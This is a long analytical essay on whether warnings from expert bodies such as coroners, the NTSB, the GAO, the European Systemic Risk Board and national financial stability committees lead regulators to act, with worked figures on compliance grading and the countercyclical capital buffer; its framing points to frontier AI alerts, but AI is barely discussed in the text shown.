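# When expert warnings about systemic risk change what regulators do, and what this means for alerts about frontier AI

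## What warning bodies do and how to tell whether a warning was heeded

A warning body is an official body that identifies dangers and advises others to act on them, but has little or no power to make rules. Financial stability boards watch for weaknesses that build up across banks and markets. Accident investigators work out why an aircraft or a train crashed, then ask regulators and companies for changes. Scientific panels assess the evidence on questions such as the state of the ozone layer, and two recent panels cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Coroners, audit offices, parliamentary committees and public inquiries do related work. They often deal with smaller matters, but they issue enough advice for researchers to count how often it is followed.

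Many warning bodies exist because of systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads and damages a whole system, such as finance, air transport or public health. A warning is a formal statement that a danger exists or is growing, with or without a proposed remedy. A recommendation is a formal request for a named body to take a specific measure. The addressee is the regulator, government or company that receives the warning or recommendation.

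### Why governments separate warning from regulating

A regulator that investigates disasters will sometimes have to investigate itself, because a crash may result from a rule it wrote badly or never enforced. The US Congress acted on this worry in 1974, when it moved the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the country's accident investigator, out of the Department of Transportation, which has broad regulatory and operational duties. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no federal agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of every other. Separation also lets a body announce a danger before anyone has decided who will pay to remove it.

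A warning body with little power to act has to rely on the people it warns, who are free to disagree. Legislatures can strengthen its position in a few ways. A duty to reply requires the addressee to answer a recommendation, often by a deadline. A stricter version, known as "act or explain", requires the addressee to follow the recommendation or justify not doing so. Some warning bodies also have a power of direction, the legal power to order an addressee to act, which makes them partly regulators.

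### The steps from warning to effect

For a warning to do any good, the addressee has to reply, accept the advice, and change a rule or take some other action in time. That action then has to lower the risk. A record can look good at one of these steps and poor at the next.

Many warnings get no reply even where the law requires one. Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate unexplained deaths, must write to anyone who may have the power to prevent further deaths. Since 2013, recipients have had 56 days to reply in writing, stating what action they have taken or why they have taken none. The coroner need not propose a remedy, as *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* points out, so these reports are warnings rather than recommendations. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* examined one set of these reports and found that National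 Health Service bodies had answered 60 of 118, government bodies 5 of 17 and professional bodies 4 of 21.

When organisations do reply to a warning, their answers can be empty. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises work by Baker and colleagues (2023), who read 210 replies to coroners' reports on mental health deaths. They found generic text, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and attempts to shift blame to another organisation.

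Governments can easily accept a recommendation without carrying it out. UK government departments formally accept nearly 90% of the recommendations of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, against about 40% for other departmental committees, according to an LSE blog article on the committee's influence. In December 2010 the House of Commons called on ministers to make a statement about any accepted recommendation still not carried out after a year, which suggests that members did not assume ministers would act on what they had accepted. The same problem affects public inquiries. In a House of Lords debate reported in Allott (2025), *Lord Bichard*, Lord Norton complained that governments often accept inquiry recommendations while nobody has any means of monitoring what happens next.

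Governments can implement about as many recommendations as they accept. According to the Nuffield Foundation summary of research by Russell and Benton, government accepted around 40% of recommendations from seven parliamentary committees between 1997 and 2010 and implemented a similar share. But even equal totals don't show that departments carried out the same recommendations they had accepted.

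The best count of action on warnings comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where since November 2009 organisations have had three months to answer a coroner's recommendation and the court has published the answers. Because published answers can be vague, Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed the recipients instead. Of 153 recipients, 90 responded, and their responses covered 164 recommendations. They had accepted and implemented 60 (37%), rejected 45 (27%), and already taken the recommended action for other reasons in the remaining 59 (36%). The 37% slightly overstates implementation, because in nine of the 60 cases the organisation had resolved to act but was still considering how.

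Action can also come too late. In the same Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025), a speaker recalled that the inquest into the fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, had made a recommendation on high-rise safety three years before Grenfell Tower was refurbished. A fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in 2017. In Victoria, coroners made recommendations an average of 35 months after a death, and that delay does not include the time recipients took to respond.

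The least understood step is whether the risk then falls. HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action*, a 2024 report from England's health safety investigator and its partner bodies, found that organisations making recommendations do not commonly know how the resulting actions affected patients. Half of the Victorian recipients doubted or would not affirm that the advice they had received would prevent deaths and injuries. *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work* (Macrae, 2025) describes one way that action can leave the danger in place. In what it calls the compliance problem, a mandatory instruction can produce box-ticking that does not address the underlying risk.

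### Why acceptance rates mislead

The usual summary of a warning body's record is its acceptance rate. Despite the name, this is the share of its recommendations that the body later records as satisfactorily carried out, not just promised. FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* reported that the NTSB's own figure was more than 80% at the time. There are at least five reasons to be careful with such numbers.

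First, the body assesses its own results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, is unusually open about how it does this. Its staff must verify what agencies claim to have done, a senior executive and a central review office check each success, and partial implementation doesn't count. But GAO still chooses the measure. Up to 2024, it reported the share of recommendations that agencies had implemented within four years. In 2024 that share was 70%, the lowest in at least five years and well short of GAO's 80% target. For 2025, GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* used a five-year window instead and reported 77%.

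By GAO's definitions, both figures cover the recommendations it made in fiscal year 2020. The later figure includes one more year of agency action, so the seven-point rise is not evidence that agencies became more responsive. GAO says it allowed the extra year because problems have grown more complex and agencies need longer, which may well be right.

Easy requests also raise a body's acceptance rate. A hypothetical body might make 90 minor requests and 10 major ones. If addressees accept and carry out 95% of the minor requests and 20% of the major ones, the overall rate is 87.5% (85.5 minor and 2 major successes out of 100), even though 80% of the major requests fail. If each minor request would prevent one unit of harm and each major request 50, the successful requests prevent 185.5 of a possible 590 units, or 31%.

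The same pattern may appear in real figures. GAO marks some unimplemented recommendations as priorities because they could save large sums or address serious risks. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) for the Department of Defense shows 17 of 79 implemented since May 2025, and the edition for the Department of Veterans Affairs shows 2 of 29. These figures are not directly comparable with the 77%, because they cover only about a year and the list by design leaves out recommendations that agencies had already implemented.

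A body that cares about its rate can improve it by asking for less. If the invented body dropped five of its ten major requests, its rate would rise from 87.5% to 91%, even though addressees would do less. UK parliamentary committees that review how past laws have worked get weaker recommendations accepted more often, and arguably write weaker ones for this reason. In the Lords debate that Allott covered, Lord Bichard was concerned about pressure on inquiry chairs to make recommendations "convenient" to officials.

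The standard advice for getting better results is to draft recommendations together with the addressee. HSSIB lists good reasons for this: the request reaches the right organisation, takes account of what it has already tried, and stays within "the art of the possible". However, an acceptance rate can't show whether those conversations made a request more workable or more timid.

A warning counts as heeded only if it was followed by a change in rules, supervision or conduct that the addressee would probably not have made otherwise. In the Victorian data, the success rate is 73% if one counts every case in which the recommended action happened, but 37% if one counts only action taken in response to the recommendation.

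The lower figure may understate the coroners' influence, though, because a warning body can have an effect before it formally warns anyone. When asked what had prompted the earlier action, recipients most often named their own internal investigation (28 of 59 cases), but they named the coroner's investigation in 12 cases and the expectation of recommendations in 6.

Hindsight also distorts the record because people remember and write about ignored warnings that came true much more than false alarms. A false alarm is a warning after which the harm does not occur, for reasons other than the action taken. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings covered only dangers that someone had pointed out and nobody had acted on. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, reviews 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation.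 Hansen and Tickner, who wrote it, judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

Their evidence is not strong enough to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case as a false alarm only if government had regulated the risk and scientists had at least "high confidence" that the danger was absent. This excluded unsettled cases and alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claimed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Those exclusions make sense for a study of overregulation, but anyone judging the reliability of warnings would want to count the ignored alarms too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*,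 objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the analysis labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Four out of 88 is also not a false-alarm rate, because the 88 cases were alleged false alarms rather than all the warnings issued.

### When a warning justifies action

A warning can deserve action even if the harm will probably never come. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *s* the share of that loss that action would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected loss of *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*). Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

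*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

Suppose a panel warns of a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $100 billion, and a new rule costing $200 million would avert half the damage. The expected saving is 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5, or $500 million, which is 2.5 times the rule's cost. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of failure is above 0.4%. If the regulator had previously put the chance at 0.1%, the warning should change its decision. A warning that moved its estimate from 1% to 3% would be just as informative but would not change the decision, because the rule was already worth adopting at 1%.

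Delay reduces *s*, the share of the damage that the rule can avert. If the regulator waits until *s* is only a tenth, the expected saving drops to $100 million, which is less than the rule costs.

If the panel issues ten such warnings about unrelated dangers and regulators act on all of them, they spend $2 billion to avert an expected $5 billion of losses. Yet there is a 90% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) that none of the ten failures would have happened even if regulators had done nothing. A panel that gave excellent advice will therefore usually have a record made up entirely of false alarms, so it would be a mistake to judge it by whether its warnings came true. A better test is whether events with a stated probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time, but for rare disasters that takes far more warnings than most bodies will ever issue.

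The rule treats a dollar of expected loss the same whether it comes from a common nuisance or a rare catastrophe, but many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe. Applying the rule also requires a cost estimate, and HSSIB found that most recommendations to the English health system come without one.

### Features that might make a difference

Several features of a warning body, its addressee and the danger itself could plausibly affect whether a warning is heeded.

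- A duty to reply. The Victorian evidence is not encouraging. An earlier survey by Watterson and colleagues, published in 2008, before the duty existed, found that organisations there accepted 39% of coroners' recommendations at least in part, close to the 37% that Sutherland and colleagues found afterwards. The two surveys used different methods, so the comparison is loose.
- A power of direction, which removes the addressee's option of declining.
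- A named addressee and a stated measure. Investigators disagree about the measure. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch used to issue hundreds of quite prescriptive recommendations and now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, leaving the solution to the recipient.
- Publication and follow-up. Reputation was an important reason for acting in 37 of the 60 accepted Victorian cases. In English healthcare, by contrast, usually nobody tracks what happens after a reply.
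- Independence from the addressee, and from anyone else who would prefer a convenient finding.
- Access to data. A body that depends on a regulator or a company for its information may learn of a danger late, or only in the form that the company chooses.
- The regulator's own mandate and cost tests. Victorian recipients who rejected advice mostly called it logistically unworkable (18 of 45 cases), irrelevant to their operations (16) or unaffordable (11).
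- Whether harm has already occurred. In 24 of the 59 Victorian cases where organisations had acted before the coroner's advice arrived, they named the death itself as a prompt. A body that warns of something that has never happened has no such help.

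## The European Systemic Risk Board and its duty to act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU's warning body for finance. It can send warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators, but it cannot order them to act. EU law requires recipients to reply to recommendations but not to warnings. The Board has sent both to many of the same countries about the same problem, so its record gives some evidence on whether a duty to reply matters.

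The Board was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2008 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière how to strengthen financial supervision. In February 2009 the group recommended reforms to make future crises less likely and less severe, according to *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010). In late 2010 the EU set up the Board along with three European supervisory authorities, one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets.

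*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) gives votes on the Board to the president and vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), the governors of the national central banks, the heads of the three supervisory authorities, one Commission representative and four people from the Board's advisory committees. With 27 member states, there are 37 votes. Central bankers hold 29 of them, unless a country sends someone from another authority in its governor's place. The ECB's president chairs the Board. No member may hold a post in the financial industry or in a national government.

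### How the Board issues and publishes its advice

When the Board identifies a significant risk, its members vote on whether to issue a warning or a recommendation. A warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present, which is 19 at full attendance. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 25 if all 37 vote. The central bankers therefore have enough votes to pass either one alone, and the other members do not.

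The Board can address warnings and recommendations to the EU as a whole, member states, national and European supervisors, the authorities that wind up failing banks, and the ECB as a bank supervisor. It can also ask the Commission to change EU legislation. It cannot address banks or other companies. Every recommendation must set a timetable for the response. The Board sends its warnings and recommendations in confidence to the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where national governments sit.

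The Board must vote again to publish, also by a two-thirds majority. Before publishing, it must tell the Council, early enough for it to react, and then the addressees, who may publish a response. In practice this takes weeks or months. The Council of the EU's *Draft Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2025), on crypto tokens, went to national officials under embargo 17 days before the Board published the final text. The Board published each of its three rounds of housing warnings 67 to 88 days after adopting them. It can also keep a warning confidential, so the public record may be incomplete.

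### Only recommendations require an answer

The duty to act or explain, set out in Article 17 of the European Union regulation, applies only to recommendations. The addressee must tell the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Board what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". The Board must also monitor what follows a warning, but nobody has to report to it. Accordingly, the warning to Luxembourg from the ESRB (2016) cites Articles 3 and 16 as its legal basis, while the recommendation to Denmark, the ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019), also cites Article 17.

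If the Board finds an explanation inadequate, it confidentially informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisors. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may then invite the Board's chair to present the finding, and the addressee may ask to take part. The regulation contains no stronger sanction.

A small team of assessors from central banks and supervisors decides whether an addressee has complied by marking each item of a recommendation. The content of the response counts for three-quarters of the mark, while proportionality (whether the response fits the size of the risk) and reporting count for an eighth each. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024) gives the scale, on which full compliance earns 1 and lesser degrees earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Inaction earns 1 if the assessors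 accept the explanation and 0 if they do not. An addressee is "fully compliant" if its weighted average is at least 0.90, "largely compliant" from 0.65 and "partially compliant" from 0.40.

The Board therefore treats an accepted explanation for not acting as equal to full compliance. This is faithful to the law, but it means that the Board's grades don't measure how often countries did what it asked, and a country graded "fully compliant" often did not.

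### The housing warnings of 2016, 2019 and 2022

In November 2016, almost six years after its creation, the ESRB published warnings for the first time, according to its annual report. They went to ministers in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The ESRB had compared risk indicators across all member states and then studied a shorter list in depth, according to its question-and-answer document (ESRB, 2016). It was concerned about household debt and high house prices. If prices fell, banks could lose money on mortgages, and indebted households could cut their spending and damage the wider economy.

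In 2019 the Board concluded that six of the eight countries it had warned in 2016 had not done enough. Only Austria and the United Kingdom did not receive a recommendation. The Board also warned the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway for the first time. In February 2022 it warned Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia, and issued recommendations to Austria and Germany (ESRB, 2022). By then seven of the original eight countries had received a recommendation, and the eighth, the United Kingdom, had left the EU.

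In most of its recommendations, the Board asked for either higher capital requirements or borrower limits. Higher capital requirements make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that they can absorb losses. Borrower limits cap the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value or the household's income. The Board also asked four of the six countries to review tax and housing policies that encouraged people to borrow too much.

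The six countries had to report back three times. Their grades come from the ESRB's first and third compliance reports, both titled *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2021 and 2023). The third report also gives the results of the second.

| Country | First round (2020) | Second round (2021) | Third round (2022) | Main measure taken | Main measure missing |
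|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely | Largely | Largely | Non-binding lending guidance | Binding borrower limits |
| Denmark | Fully | Largely | Partially | Higher bank capital | Tighter borrower limits |
| Finland | Largely | Partially | Fully | Non-binding limit tied to income | Binding limit tied to income |
| Luxembourg | Fully | Fully | Fully | Binding limit tied to home value | Limit tied to income |
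| Netherlands | Partially | Partially | Largely | Higher bank capital | Lower limit tied to home value |
| Sweden | Fully | Largely | Fully | Higher bank capital | Tighter borrower limits |

In the first round, the six countries had acted on only 7 of 17 items, but the assessors rated three of the countries "fully compliant". They accepted the explanation for not acting in 8 of the other 10 cases, mostly because tightening credit during the COVID-19 pandemic could have deepened the downturn.

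By the third round, the assessors counted action on 13 of 18 items. But their country chapters describe five cases of inaction (two in Denmark and one each in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) and one Finnish item that they did not assess, which leaves 12. Four of the 12 were reviews of tax and housing policy that had just fallen due. Sweden's answer on that item listed reforms going back to 2016, three years before the Board made its recommendation. Without those four reviews, the countries had acted on 8 of 13 items.

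### Denmark, item by item

In 2019, the Board asked Denmark to raise bank capital requirements, monitor the housing market closely, and review policies that encourage heavy borrowing. It also asked Denmark to tighten its borrower limits if the monitoring showed that many new borrowers could not cope with a downturn, and to raise the minimum down payment if house prices became more overvalued.

In the first round, Denmark had acted on monitoring, one of the four items then due, and the assessors graded it "fully compliant". They were stricter in the second round, grading Denmark "materially non-compliant" on both borrower limits and down payments.

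By the third round, Denmark's own monitoring gave good grounds for action. Household debt stood at 241% of income in 2021, the highest in Europe. More than half of new lending went to people borrowing over four times their income, and interest-only loans made up 47% of mortgage debt. But Denmark adopted neither lending measure. It first gave no answer, because it had only a caretaker government after the November 2022 election. Later it argued that house prices were falling, that debt was lower relative to the economy than before the financial crisis, and that rules introduced between 2014 and 2018 already contained the risk.

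The ESRB assessors rejected this. House prices had started to fall only after the period under review, and the older rules were already in force when the Board judged the risk too high.

Denmark raised its countercyclical buffer, a layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The rate went from 1% to 2.5% in two steps. But Denmark's own Systemic Risk Council was already working towards 2.5%, so the Board's recommendation probably made little difference. On housing policy, Denmark kept its tax relief on mortgage interest and pointed to plans for student housing and a new property tax system from 2024. The assessors considered this a limited step in the right direction.

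The marks below come from applying the 2024 report's scale to the grades in the 2023 report. The same calculation reproduces the overall grades of the other five countries.

| Item | Weight | Content | Proportionality | Reporting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bank capital | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Monitor the market | 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Tighten borrower limits | 1/9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
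| Raise the down payment | 1/9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Review housing policies | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Denmark's weighted total is 0.64, just below the 0.65 needed for "largely compliant". It lost marks on every item for replying late. If it had replied on time, its total would have been 0.70, moving it up a grade without any change in policy. It also received a quarter of the content marks for two measures it had not taken, because the assessors marked them on the scale for action instead of the one for inaction. Over the three rounds, Denmark's grade fell while the number of items it acted on rose from one to three.

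### What the other countries did

The Netherlands did better than Denmark despite an equally clear refusal. The Board wanted it to lower its mortgage cap, which let people borrow the full value of a home. The governing coalition had agreed not to, because a lower cap would make it harder for first-time buyers to get a home. The assessors gave this refusal no marks for content. But the Dutch central bank had made banks hold more capital against mortgages, and the government had cut several tax advantages for homeowners, so the country scored 0.71 and was rated "largely compliant".

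Finland's top grade is even more misleading. Its supervisor recommended that loan payments, calculated at a stressed interest rate, should not exceed 60% of a borrower's income. The Board also wanted a binding limit, which needed a new law. Because Finland had not passed that law, the assessors decided that the limit could not apply yet and gave it a weight of zero, which removed the hardest item from the third-round grade.

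Belgium and Luxembourg went further on borrower limits. Belgium's central bank issued lending guidance in October 2019, a month after the Board published its recommendation. The share of loans that were large relative to the value of the home then fell substantially, but Flanders abolished a generous tax break for homebuyers at almost the same time as the guidance took effect, so it's hard to say how much the guidance contributed to the fall. In Luxembourg, the law needed for such limits was still only a proposal in 2019, three years after the warning, according to the local news outlet Delano. Luxembourg introduced a binding limit in January 2021.

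Austria is the best evidence that the Board can influence regulators. The Board warned Austria in 2016 and recommended binding limits on mortgage lending in December 2021. Eight months later, Austria capped mortgages at 90% of a home's value, payments at 40% of income and terms at 35 years, with some exceptions. Banks that broke the rules could be fined.

Germany, which received its recommendation at the same time, introduced new capital buffers but no borrower limits. It told the ESRB assessors that its data were too poor to justify a limit tied to income, and they accepted this. They also accepted the lack of a limit on loans relative to home values, where the main evidence of improvement came from a single credit broker. The assessors rated both countries "fully compliant".

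The eight countries acted on the Board's requests for more bank capital more often than on its requests for borrower limits. The Board asked five of them for more capital. Four did it, and Austria gave an accepted explanation for not doing so. The Board asked all eight about borrower limits, in some cases only if their monitoring showed a need. Two adopted binding limits, two issued non-binding ones, and four did neither. FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools* describes such caps as "deeply unpopular", which seems to explain much of the difference. Higher capital requirements fall on banks, and most voters never notice them, but a borrower limit stops particular people from buying a home.

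### Did the duty to reply make the difference?

The duty to act or explain appears at first to work better than a warning alone. Three years after receiving only a warning, six of eight countries still fell short of what the Board wanted, while Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg each introduced new lending rules within about 16 months of a published recommendation.

But unlike the warnings, the recommendations also named specific measures and set deadlines. They came later too, when some governments had been preparing for years. Luxembourg's law had already been proposed, and house prices across the EU were rising by about 10% a year when Austria received its recommendation. On the other hand, the Board sent recommendations only to countries that had responded poorly to a warning, which makes the results look worse than they would for a random group.

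The second round of warnings also worked better. Of the five countries warned in 2019, only Germany received a recommendation in the next round. In that recommendation, the ESRB (2022) noted that some of the others had acted after their warnings, particularly the Czech Republic, which had created a legal framework for borrower limits. The second round may have worked better because governments had by then seen the Board follow up a warning with a recommendation, or because these countries had less left to do.

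My best reading of the evidence would be too strong if it credited the duty to reply alone.

It seems that a specific request, a deadline and a duty to reply work better together than a bare warning, but that even together they rarely get a government to adopt an unpopular measure.

### The general warning and the stablecoin recommendation

In September 2022 the Board issued a general warning about the EU financial system, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices and inflation. Warnings do not require a response, so there are no compliance grades for this one.

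The Board's 2025 recommendation on stablecoins tests whether the duty to act or explain works on a more powerful addressee, the Commission. Stablecoins are crypto tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually backed by the issuer's reserves of cash or similar assets. In some schemes, a company in the EU and a partner outside it issue interchangeable tokens, and each holds part of the reserves.

The ESRB's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 September 2025* (2025) explains that in a panic, holders from around the world might all ask the EU company for their money. Suppose a scheme has €2 billion of reserves in the EU and €8 billion abroad. If holders ask the EU company for €3 billion, it is €1 billion short until its partner sends more, and foreign authorities might block the transfer.

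The Board first asked the Commission to treat such schemes as not permitted under MiCA, the EU's existing crypto rules. If the Commission disagreed, the Board wanted safeguards, including checks that foreign rules are as strict as the EU's. The Commission's reply to the first request was due by 31 December 2025, and most of the other replies were due by the end of 2026.

The Commission was unenthusiastic. Howcroft reported for Reuters that its spokesperson called MiCA "robust and proportionate", and the law firm Reed Smith took the Commission's press statements of October 2025 as a sign that it did not share the Board's major concerns. ECRI's *Stablecoins and MiCA* (2025) made a serious case against a ban, arguing that MiCA already provides a legal basis for joint issuance, that targeted measures could deal with the risks, and that a ban would push Europeans towards offshore tokens with less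 protection.

In 2026 the European Parliament voted 390 to 86 for a report that recommends regulating joint issuance of stablecoins instead of banning it, according to Ledger Insights' *EU Parliament backs stablecoin multi-issuance, dismissing ban proposal*. The Commission also opened a consultation on MiCA that has a substantial part on joint issuance and closes on 30 August, Ledger Insights reported.

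The Commission could reject the ban and still be graded "largely compliant". Five of the ten parts of the recommendation are addressed to it. If it fully carried out the four besides the ban, and the assessors weighted all five equally, it would score at least 0.80.

### Central bankers as judges, and the problem of delay

One objection to the Board is that central bankers dominate it and judge one another. Of the six people who assessed the housing recommendations in the third round, three worked for authorities in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, two of the countries under review. Grades were also high in a separate assessment of how countries set their countercyclical buffers, which found every addressee fully or largely compliant, according to JD Supra. The housing assessors were not always consistent. They gave identical sets of marks to Luxembourg's borrower limits and Germany's monitoring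 and income limits, but rated Luxembourg's "largely compliant" and Germany's "fully compliant".

To guard against leniency, the Board has two assessors examine each country and lets nobody grade their own authority. The assessors also gave the Dutch and Danish governments failing grades on borrower limits, which one would not expect if they were protecting fellow members. But central bankers often want the same measures as the Board and depend on governments to adopt them, so they have little reason to be lenient with a finance ministry. Leniency is probably more likely when the addressee is another central bank.

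Central banks' dominance of the Board also affects what it warns about. The ECB proposed the stablecoin recommendation, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Ledger Insights' *EU Systemic Risk Board recommends banning multi issuance stablecoins*. This makes the recommendation weaker as independent confirmation of the ECB's view, though the concerns may still be right.

The other main objection is that the Board acts late. It issued its recommendation to Austria five years after its warning. Germany's new countercyclical buffer took effect in February 2023, but new mortgage lending had been falling since mid-2022. The ESRB assessors replied that falling prices did not remove the underlying weaknesses, because households still had large debts. This is a good defence of capital requirements, which can help banks absorb losses on existing loans. The argument is weaker for borrower limits, because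 they affect only new loans and help most before or during a boom.

The Board can also point out that it issued its 2016 warnings years before the market downturn, and that governments caused much of the later delay. It acted at an earlier stage on stablecoins, when only two companies had permission to run joint schemes in the EU.

The European Union regulation required the Commission to report by the end of 2024 on whether the Board's mission or organisation needed a review, including possible alternatives to the current model. The amendment the EU adopted in October 2025 was much narrower. It changed the rules on sharing information but did not change the Board's membership, its voting rules or the duty to act or explain.

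## National financial stability committees and the power to act

The European Systemic Risk Board has one set of powers, so we can't tell from its record how a body with different powers would have done. National committees allow a better comparison because their powers vary. Some can set requirements for banks, some can only recommend them, and many do little beyond holding meetings. Rochelle Edge of the US Federal Reserve and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, collected data on 58 countries to see whether these differences affect what gets done. Their studies are the best statistical evidence on the question.

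Most of the committees are fairly new. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted 12 before the 2008 financial crisis and 47 by 2017. Most have three or four member agencies, usually the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. The other 11 countries in their study leave the job to a single agency, nearly always the central bank.

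### The countercyclical capital buffer

To compare the committees, Edge and Liang needed an action that every country could take and that somebody had to decide on. They chose the countercyclical capital buffer, the requirement that Denmark raised to 2.5%. The Basel III international banking rules introduced it in 2010 so that authorities could demand extra capital from banks when credit is growing fast. At Denmark's rate, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another €2.5 billion of shareholders' money. Banks usually get a year to raise it, but authorities can release the buffer immediately in a downturn.

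Raising the buffer is a good sign that an authority is willing to act early. It imposes a cost during a boom to guard against a crisis that may never come, and if it works, nobody can easily prove it. Authorities also have to review the rate regularly, so not raising it is a choice they make repeatedly. By May 2019, 14 of the 58 countries had used the buffer.

The measure has become less useful since then. According to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024), some authorities now set the buffer above zero even when risks are neither low nor high. The United Kingdom already had such a policy during the study period. A positive rate in one of these countries may therefore be the normal setting.

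### How Edge and Liang graded the committees

The grades depend on four features: whether a law established the committee, whether it has a chair, whether it votes, and whether it has tools. A tool could be the power to set a requirement, the right to make a regulator act or explain, or a formal role in recommending the buffer. Edge and Liang then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group committees with similar features. Thirteen committees had all four features, and another eight had everything except tools. The weakest group also had 13 committees, most of which rested on informal agreements, and only three of them voted.

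Edge and Liang (2019) got similar results when they first graded the committees in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, using a narrower definition of tools. Only 12 of the 47 committees had both good processes and good tools, and 23 lacked at least two of the basic features. Central banks did not make up for weak committees by having stronger powers of their own.

One explanation is that many governments wanted to be seen responding to the crisis. Political scientists call it symbolic delegation when politicians create a body to show angry voters that somebody is now responsible, without giving it much power. If that were true of every committee, strong committees should act no more often than weak ones.

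### What the strongest committees did differently

Edge and Liang estimated the chance that a country's buffer was above zero in a given year from 2015 to 2019. They controlled for credit growth in the previous two years, economic growth, inflation and the cost of rescuing banks after 2007. The table shows their estimates beside simple counts from their list of the 14 countries that used the buffer.

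| Type of committee | Countries | Used the buffer by May 2019 | Estimated chance of use in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 13 | 7 | 21% |
| In between | 21 | 2 | 15% |
| Weakest | 13 | 2 | 7% |
| No committee | 11 | 3 | 17% |

Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. They also responded more to rapid credit growth. When credit growth was one standard deviation above average in each of the previous two years, the estimated chance of using the buffer rose from 21% to 50% with a strong committee and from 7% to 18% with a weak one.

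But countries with a strong committee were only slightly more likely to act than countries with no committee, where a single agency has nobody to coordinate with. A strong committee with two member agencies had a 50% chance of using the buffer, against 12% for one with five. Leaving aside a committee's other features, countries whose committee had more than three members were less likely to act than countries that left the job to one agency. Of the 47 committees, 29 are that large.

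The study can't show how much voting matters by itself, because it includes voting only as part of the grade, and every committee in the strongest group had a chair, a legal basis and tools as well as votes.

Edge and Liang also found that the chance of the buffer being used was 45% to 50% where the committee or the finance ministry set it, or where the committee formally advised on it, and 13% to 14% where a bank regulator or central bank was in charge. This is surprising, because economists usually expect politicians to put off unpopular measures. Edge and Liang suggest that a new authority had to build a process for judging risk, and so became clearly accountable for the result, while bank regulators carried on with their older job of checking individual banks.

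That may be right, but the finding is based on very few countries. Committees or finance ministries set the buffer in only six countries, and four of those (Denmark, France, Norway and the United Kingdom) used it. Central banks used it in 6 of 34 countries, and separate bank regulators in 4 of 15. The estimate for committees that only advise was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

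### Do strong committees cause action?

Countries that want to restrain their banks may both build strong committees and raise the buffer, even if the committees themselves make no difference. Countries with the strongest committees did have more reason to be careful, having spent an average of about 6% of GDP on bank rescues after 2007, twice as much as those with the weakest. But the effect of a strong committee remained when Edge and Liang controlled for this cost. Wealth is also an unlikely explanation, because the two groups were about equally rich.

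They then tried a model with two linked equations, one predicting which countries build strong committees and the other predicting which countries use the buffer. They again found the committee effect. However, none of the factors in the first equation, such as crisis costs, income and the rule of law, significantly predicted which countries had strong committees. The model therefore had little information to remove the influence of a country's prior wish to act.

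Countries with strong committees did not demand more extra capital from their most important banks, as we would expect if strong committees were just a sign of toughness. This is some evidence against the toughness explanation, but international rules leave countries little choice over these surcharges. Of the 30 countries whose minimum surcharge was 1% or more, 25 had chosen exactly 1%.

The result also depends heavily on the UK and France, whose committees are the only ones that set the buffer themselves. When Edge and Liang took these two out of the strongest group, the estimated effect fell by about two-fifths and just missed the usual threshold for even weak statistical significance. Hong Kong also complicates the result, because it counts as a success for strong committees even though its central bank sets the buffer on its own.

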